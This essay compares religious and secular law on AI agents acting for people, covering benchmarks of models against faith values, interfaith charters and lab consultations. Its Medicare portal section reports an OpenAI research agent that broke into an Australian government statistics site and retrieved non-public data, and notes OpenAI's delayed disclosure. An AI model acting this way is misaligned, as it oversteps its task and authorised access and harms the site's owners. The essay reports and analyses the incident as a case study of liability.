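A lawyer could object that existing law already covers most of this. Under the common law, an agent generally may not delegate his authority without his principal's consent. A principal is bound by what his agent reasonably appears to have authority to do, which protects a seller who could not have known about the $800 limit. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. A Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's service and held the company responsible. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system can sometimes avoid the consequences if the system gave him no chance to correct it.

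The Talmud's rule on the forewarned ox also has a close equivalent in secular law. Common-law courts traditionally held the owner of a tame animal strictly liable for an injury if he already knew that the animal was dangerous in that way. Product liability law makes manufacturers liable for defects and for failing to warn about known dangers, and the European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers software. European law also requires human oversight for high-risk uses of AI. A developer could therefore get rules on sub-delegation, known failures and record-keeping from secular law alone.

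The objection is largely right about liability, but it depends on the secular rules being settled. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how agency law will adapt to systems that learn and act on their own, because its concepts of intent and consent do not fit such systems easily. Jewish and Islamic jurists have worked through many cases of intermediaries that lack full understanding or legal capacity, including children, slaves, animals and courtyards. These cases do not bind a secular court, but they may help a judge see which distinctions matter.

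Religious law is more distinctive where it imposes requirements before any harm occurs. In an ordinary negligence case, a company can argue that it took reasonable care because no other company watches its agents all the time. Rav Hisda's rule doesn't allow that defence, but it comes from the law of Sabbath boundaries, and a rabbi would have to justify extending it to companies.

Ordinary law also offers little guidance on lawful but sinful purposes, or on the character of people who delegate. If a manager approves everything his agent proposes and nothing goes wrong, nobody has a claim against him. Elden would still think the manager had lost something. For a company that already has good lawyers and a cautious safety team, the frameworks add a few questions about supervision and people. An Islamic bank or a Catholic hospital gains more, because it needs rules that its own members accept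 as binding, even if a secular court would reach the same result.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Between about four and five in the morning, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company said its models "took actions we did not intend", Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

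The application of religious rules to this case is original and does not report a ruling by any rabbi, mufti or church body.

OpenAI was the principal. It set the task, ran the agent and could have stopped it, and no customer was involved. Ferreira distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running, from the principal for whom it acts, but here one company was both. Under Islamic law, OpenAI could not shift the debt to a wakil (agent), because the software cannot owe anything and there was no intermediary company. In Jewish law, the duty to guard dangerous property fits better than the rules on sending an agent to do wrong, since the task was research and there is no sign that anyone ordered a break-in.

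It is less clear whether OpenAI had been warned. The agent's failed attempt on the other health body came shortly before the breach, but two attempts in one morning would not satisfy the ox rule, which requires three separate days. The rule about watching is more useful, because a person following the agent's work could have seen the first attempt and stopped the agent before the second.

A credential such as a delegation token would probably not have prevented the breach. It could have shown the portal that the visitor was OpenAI's agent with permission to read public statistics, but an agent that gets round a website's controls does not need to present one. Better records inside OpenAI might have helped investigators trace the agent sooner.

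As the principal and owner, OpenAI is the obvious party to make repairs, but the loss is hard to define. The agent obtained files but, as far as OpenAI could tell, deleted nothing, and the weakness in the portal already existed. The government's spending on its investigation is indirect damage, for which a rabbinical court might award nothing. The Ottoman code requires a transgression, which a jurist could find in OpenAI's decision to let an agent without the usual safeguards reach other people's websites. The Talmud also treats looking into a neighbour's courtyard as a kind of damage, for which the usual remedy is a wall. By analogy, OpenAI's first duty would be to help fix the weakness in the portal. It did offer to brief Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and to supply evidence.

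OpenAI first told Services Australia about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after retrospectively reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. For up to 54 days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 more days without telling the agency, and someone else could have found and used the same weakness in that time.

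The law of damages deals with only part of this. Once OpenAI had documented the breach, it resembled an owner who has learned that his ox gores, and it would have had little excuse if another agent had done the same. But those rules warn the owner so that he will restrain the animal, and give less guidance on when he must tell his neighbour. The Jewish exemption from fines for people who confess, as Nevins describes it, sets no deadline, so it gives a company little reason to hurry. Resolution 258, which requires people to use AI honestly and transparently, is a better basis for criticising the delay. An evaluator could measure how long it took to discover a violation and how long it then took to tell the victim.

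Australian officials were slow as well. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and Information Age reports that staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after the email. Albanese said investigators would also look at why government systems failed to detect the breach. If disclosure, like a dismissal under wakala, took effect only when the other party learned of it, OpenAI would have had to make sure someone at Services Australia had read its email.

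## Testing models against religious values, and disagreement among believers

The UK's AI Security Institute counts how often an agent breaks limits that almost everyone accepts, such as leaving other people's computers alone. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure whether a language model's answers fit the values of a particular religion, which is a more contested standard. Most of their tests examine the advice a model gives and offer little evidence about what an AI agent would do on a believer's behalf.

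### Scoring answers against a faith

*IslamTrust* tests models on ethical principles that the Sunni schools share. ELTE's *IslamTrust Project Presented at MusIML Workshop Co-located With NeurIPS 2025* (2025) describes it as the work of a thesis student, Abderraouf Lahmar, and three colleagues. It has 406 multiple-choice questions in Arabic and English on subjects such as everyday decisions and common misconceptions about Islam. The best of the leading Arabic-focused models tested scored 71.43% in Arabic and 61.58% in English, or 66.5% overall.

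These scores depend on the answer key. *Dataset Card for IslamTrust* (Lahmar, Arafat and colleagues, 2025) lists two websites, IslamQA.info and IslamQA.org, as its main sources. The first has a Salafi outlook and the second mostly collects Hanafi answers, so a question on which they differ would not test consensus. In *Sacred or Synthetic*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) instead tested models on each school's rulings and found that performance varied among the schools. They also checked whether models decline to answer when unsure. All their models did worse in Arabic, the reverse of the IslamTrust result, so a model's score on one Islamic test is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

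The best-known Christian test comes from Gloo, an American company that supplies technology to churches. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) put 807 questions to 20 models. The questions, reviewed by a panel of human experts, cover seven areas of life, including health, money and faith. Language models acting as Christian experts scored the open-ended answers. The models tested averaged 78 out of 100 on general criteria and 61 on Christian criteria. For faith, the average was 79 on general criteria but 48 on Christian criteria, while for health the difference was smaller, at 80 and 75. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (June 2026) found much the same pattern.

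Part of the 17-point gap reflects the judges' criteria. In one of Skytland and colleagues' examples, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend and doesn't mention religion. An answer that suggests keeping a journal and seeing a therapist scores poorly, while one that cites Ephesians and recommends prayer scores well. A Jewish or atheist user could reasonably prefer the first answer, so the test partly penalises models for not assuming that the user is a Christian. Gloo also has a commercial interest in the result, because it trains its own models on Christian material. When it launched the test, it announced that they beat others by more than 30 points on faith.

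A consortium of four American religious universities asked 1,125 adults in the United States how often they expected religion to appear in AI answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that they expected it in 59% of answers about grief and 45% of answers about ethics, while models mentioned it in 16% and 5%. A model that quoted scripture in every answer would also miss these expectations, by mentioning religion far too often. The survey covered only Americans, and expecting religion in an answer is not quite the same as wanting it.

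*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) avoids Gloo's difficulty by varying what the model knows about the user. It contains 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, which language models drafted from respected texts, including the Catholic Catechism, a thirteenth-century collection of hadith, and *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century Jewish work on ethics. Team members trained in the relevant tradition checked samples of the Sunni, Jewish and Catholic material. Each model tested gives advice, the user pushes back, and the model answers again. Two language models score the exchange from -1, for advice that goes against the user's tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise member of it would endorse.

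| Model | User's faith unstated | Faith stated in one line | One-page guide to the faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | -0.42 | -0.12 | +0.37 |

The table gives average scores after the pushback. Most of the models evidently have the knowledge to advise a believer but often fail to recognize that the user is one. In one dilemma, a new employee's weekly client call clashes with Friday congregational prayer, and he has decided to pray alone at his desk. Inkling, given no label for his religion, explained the obligation correctly but then told him that only he could decide whether to set it aside. Both judges marked it down for treating a duty as a preference. Gemini was both a judge and one of the models tested, but the ranking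 was almost the same under either judge alone.

Kadous and colleagues score advice against the tradition's texts even if the user sees the matter differently, which assumes a debatable view of the user's authority. In one conversation, a Catholic has to make medical decisions for a dying father in a place where assisted dying is legal. GPT-5.6 Terra first gives an answer the judge considers faithful. When the user asks it to set religion aside and say what would be sensible, it does so, and its score falls from +1 to -1. A priest might well refuse such a request. It is less clear whether an agent should, because a principal can ordinarily change his instructions, though Jewish law expects a human agent to refuse an order to sin.

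### Answers and actions

Skytland and colleagues took one answer to each question and gave the models no tools. VirtueBench, from the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, comes closest in this literature to testing conduct. As Kadous and colleagues describe it, the model must choose between a virtuous option that requires a sacrifice and an easier one that comes with an excuse. Models that could identify the virtuous option in the abstract chose it much less often under this pressure, and they did worst on courage. The same institute had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. Showing a model scripture changed how it played if it could deliberate.

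These choices are hypothetical. The model doesn't control a calendar, a credit card or a password, so the results can't show whether it would keep to its principles during a long task. An evaluator could adapt the Friday prayer dilemma fairly easily. The agent would manage the employee's calendar, with one line saying that he is a practising Muslim, and a client would propose a call at prayer time. Over 100 runs, the evaluator would count how often the agent accepted, suggested another hour or asked the employee. Asking is probably right the first time, since he may already have an arrangement with his manager, but asking every week would suggest that the agent had learned little from his answer.

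### Checklists and charters

Several religious bodies have written principles instead of tests. One example is *DELTA*, which the philosopher Meghan Sullivan created and the University of Notre Dame's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good launched in September 2025. The name stands for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. Delegation falls under the principle of agency, which holds that as AI systems come to "act for us", people should guard the decisions that only a human conscience ought to make. The framework does not list those decisions, so a Catholic hospital that adopted it would still have to decide whether renewing a prescription is among them.

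The Rome Call for AI Ethics has six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. In January 2023, representatives of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel joined its original Catholic and corporate signatories. The principle of accountability requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. In the case of the $950 laptop, that rules out blaming the software, but it does not settle who among the user, the developer and the seller is responsible.

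The Riyadh Charter of 2024 came from the Saudi data and AI authority and ICESCO, an organisation of Muslim-majority states concerned with education, science and culture. It sets out principles for AI in the Islamic world that are meant to fit Islamic values. Because the charter is public policy, a jurist would not treat it as settling questions of fiqh, such as whether an agent's purchase binds its user.

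The three documents are so broad that religious leaders could sign all of them without agreeing on a single case in which an agent exceeded its mandate. This breadth helped bring together a rabbi, a Muslim scholar and a Vatican archbishop in 2023. It also makes the documents hard to use as checklists, since an engineer cannot tell from them whether a particular product passes.

### Influence and publicity

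Anthropic has had the most visible contact with religious bodies. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah said at the launch of Leo XIV's encyclical that the moral questions about AI "are not questions a lab can answer" and that religious traditions had considered them for millennia (Fortune, *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong*, 2026). His appearance doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the encyclical, or that the encyclical has changed how Claude behaves.

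Anthropic had already begun consulting religious thinkers. About 15 Christian leaders visited the company in late March, and an April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. They discussed Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses in training, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* reports that the March meeting also covered how to answer grieving users and whether an AI could be a "child of God". These two subjects have little to do with how much authority an agent should have to spend its user's money.

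OpenAI joined Anthropic at the Faith-AI Covenant, an interfaith round table in New York. The companies had published no specific recommendations from it by mid-May, according to Turkmenistan Live's *Anthropic обсудила этику ИИ с представителями мировых религий* (2026).

Participants mostly thought Anthropic was sincere. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, rejected the charge of "ethics washing", or borrowing religion's moral standing to improve a company's image. But he also told Scientific American that people at his meeting wondered what to do with the information once they had it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that working out executives' intentions is the best use of anyone's time and would instead look at their conduct and commercial incentives.

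By that standard, there is limited evidence of influence. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) says the company has talked with members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Engages 15 Groups in Frontier AI Wisdom Dialogues* reports that a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation led researchers to give Claude a tool for recalling its ethical commitments at critical moments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, according to TraeAI's summary of Anthropic's post. Most consultations lack evidence of such a change in a model's behaviour. But the company ran the tests itself, and a reminder of any ethical commitments, religious or secular, might have worked equally well.

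Rabbi Mois Navon, who teaches AI ethics at Ben Gurion University, gave Anthropic a 35-page critique of Claude's constitution. He argued that morality cannot be reduced to a list of rules and asked whose values Claude would have, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*. If Anthropic published its answer, saying which points it accepted and why it rejected the others, roughly as a responsum does with earlier rabbis' opinions, outsiders could judge his influence.

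### Whose religion?

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Averaging works for quantities, but if one authority forbids a transaction and another permits it, there may be no halfway position that anybody holds.

The anthropologist Webb Keane makes a different objection in Fortune, that companies treat religion as a rule book from which they can extract principles. He thinks this approach suits the scriptural religions but distorts traditions that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. Even for Judaism and Islam, where law is central, the principle is often less useful than the dispute over how to apply it. A developer who extracted only "there is no agency for transgression" from the Talmud would miss the disagreement between Ravina and Rav Sama about why the rule doesn't apply to a courtyard.

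Disagreement within a religion can cause as much difficulty as disagreement between religions. Kadous and colleagues first wrote 100 scenarios and one guide for Protestants in general. With the guide, models averaged +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios and +0.32 on Methodist ones, so the test was measuring which church the guide resembled. The researchers then had a language model answer 50 everyday pastoral questions seven times, each time from the texts of a different Protestant tradition. The practical advice was the same on 78% of the questions, differed in emphasis on 6%, and conflicted on 16%, mainly over force, oaths, bodily and calendar rules, and money and household matters.

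The final test uses 36 of the questions on which the seven agreed. That is sensible for a test, but it makes the models look better than they are, because it leaves out the questions on which a Baptist or an Anglican most needs an answer from their own church. The 78% figure is also uncertain, because models from a single family both wrote the answers and compared them.

### The public reason objection

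Many people who deal with AI agents share none of these faiths. The American philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens should justify basic laws to one another with reasons that people of other religions, or of none, could reasonably accept, a requirement he called public reason. A parliament that banned autonomous weapons only because Genesis describes human beings as made in God's image would not meet this requirement, even if the ban had merit.

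The objection has less force outside legislation. A Muslim who tells his own agent to avoid interest isn't imposing anything on anyone. A developer's default settings fall somewhere between his case and a law, because customers can switch products but a few companies set the defaults for hundreds of millions of people.

Believers can answer that the existing defaults aren't neutral either. Kadous and colleagues found that models that don't know a user's religion tend to treat personal choice as the highest good, vows as negotiable and guilt as a symptom to relieve. Skytland and colleagues call a similar pattern "procedural secularism". Both groups have a point, so a developer owes users a justification for a secular default too. But a religious default wouldn't necessarily be easier to justify to people outside that religion.

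Another reply is that believers can translate their reasons into secular terms. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks religious citizens may argue in religious terms in public, as long as someone puts the argument into generally accessible language before it becomes law. The rule about the forewarned ox loses almost nothing in translation, because its point is that an owner who knows of a danger has a stronger duty to prevent it. The dignity of someone made in God's image translates into human dignity, though a secular reader may then ask why dignity requires a human decision when a machine would kill fewer people. Rabba's objection to a noisy mill hardly translates, since it concerns contempt for the Sabbath. The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objects to asking for translations, because some believers think they ought to base their views of justice on their faith, and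 the request burdens them more than it burdens secular citizens.

People may not need shared reasons if they reach the same conclusion. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that supporters of opposed ideologies drew up a list of human rights together in the 1940s and agreed on the rights, provided nobody asked them why.

### A stranger's card and a food bank's savings

Maritain's approach suits Variant C, in which an agent uses a stranger's account to get a discount. The rabbis, the Muslim jurists, Aquinas and secular law all condemn this, so a developer doesn't have to decide whose reason is best before training a model to leave other people's accounts alone.

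The reasons behind a shared conclusion start to matter when the facts change. Suppose the user is having a severe asthma attack, and the agent can get an inhaler in time only by charging $60 to a flatmate's stored card. All three traditions give life priority over property, so they would probably still agree on the purchase, but they differ over repayment. The *Shulchan Aruch* says that a person who takes another's property to save himself must intend to pay for it, and the Ottoman *Majalla* holds that necessity does not cancel another person's rights. Aquinas writes that extreme need makes what a person takes his own, which casts doubt on whether he owes anything. Training a model only on the shared conclusion that stealing is wrong would give it no guidance on whether to buy the inhaler or whether the $60 must be repaid.

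The three religions reach different conclusions about interest. If a synagogue, a Catholic parish and a mosque ran a food bank together and asked an agent to put its $20,000 reserve wherever it would safely earn the most, the agent might choose a bank account paying 4%, or $800 a year. The parish would have no objection, because the Catholic Church, which condemned lending at interest in the Middle Ages, now accepts moderate rates. The synagogue would want to know who owns the bank, because Jewish law forbids interest between Jews. The mosque would probably refuse, since the International Islamic Fiqh Academy prohibits bank interest, although scholars at al-Azhar in Cairo approved fixed returns on deposits in 2002.

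The three share no conclusion here, but there may be an option that none of them forbids. An Islamic bank could invest the money and share the profit. Rabbis should find the arrangement familiar, because observant Jews often avoid the ban on interest with a *heter iska*, a contract that turns a loan into a joint investment. If the account earned 3%, the food bank would receive $600 a year, giving up $200 a year to keep its partners together.

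The partners may think that trade-off is fair. A developer couldn't apply the same method to everybody, because an agent that avoided whatever any religion forbids would refuse to buy pork for an atheist. Sometimes no option is acceptable to everyone. If a supermarket offers the food bank fresh bread every Saturday morning, the synagogue may want the agent to stop arranging collections until nightfall, while the parish and the mosque may want the bread before it goes stale. The three congregations have to settle that among themselves.
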